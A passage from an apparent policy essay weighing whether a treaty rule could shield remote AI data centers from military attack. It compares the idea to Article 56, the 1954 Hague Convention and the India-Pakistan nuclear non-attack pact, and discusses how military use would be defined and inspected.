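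But remoteness would also weaken the humanitarian reason for the rule. Article 56 protects nuclear power stations because radiation from a damaged one could harm huge numbers of people. A remote data center without a reactor poses no such danger, and if it only trains models, few civilians depend on it from day to day. Governments' main reason to protect it would be to prevent a war. Marking some sites could also suggest that unmarked ones were fair targets, including shared data centers in cities, where a strike would do civilians more harm.

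The rule would also have to deal with military use. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property offers special protection to shelters for art treasures if they are far enough from industrial centers and important military targets and have no military use. Governments have registered very few. A remote AI campus could meet the distance requirement, but its owner could start training a military model there overnight with no change visible from outside. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) discusses which computing work should be allowed in which countries, and under what conditions. A protection rule would similarly have to define which work keeps a site safe from attack, and applying that definition would probably require inspections.

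If the rule did not protect military campuses, an attacker could bomb almost any frontier data center and claim that the armed forces were using it. The rule would also leave out many of the projects that rivals fear most. Protecting every listed campus would avoid arguments about use, but each government would then have to agree not to attack a site where its rival might be training AI for war. India and Pakistan accepted a similar risk when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, including plants that make material for nuclear weapons.
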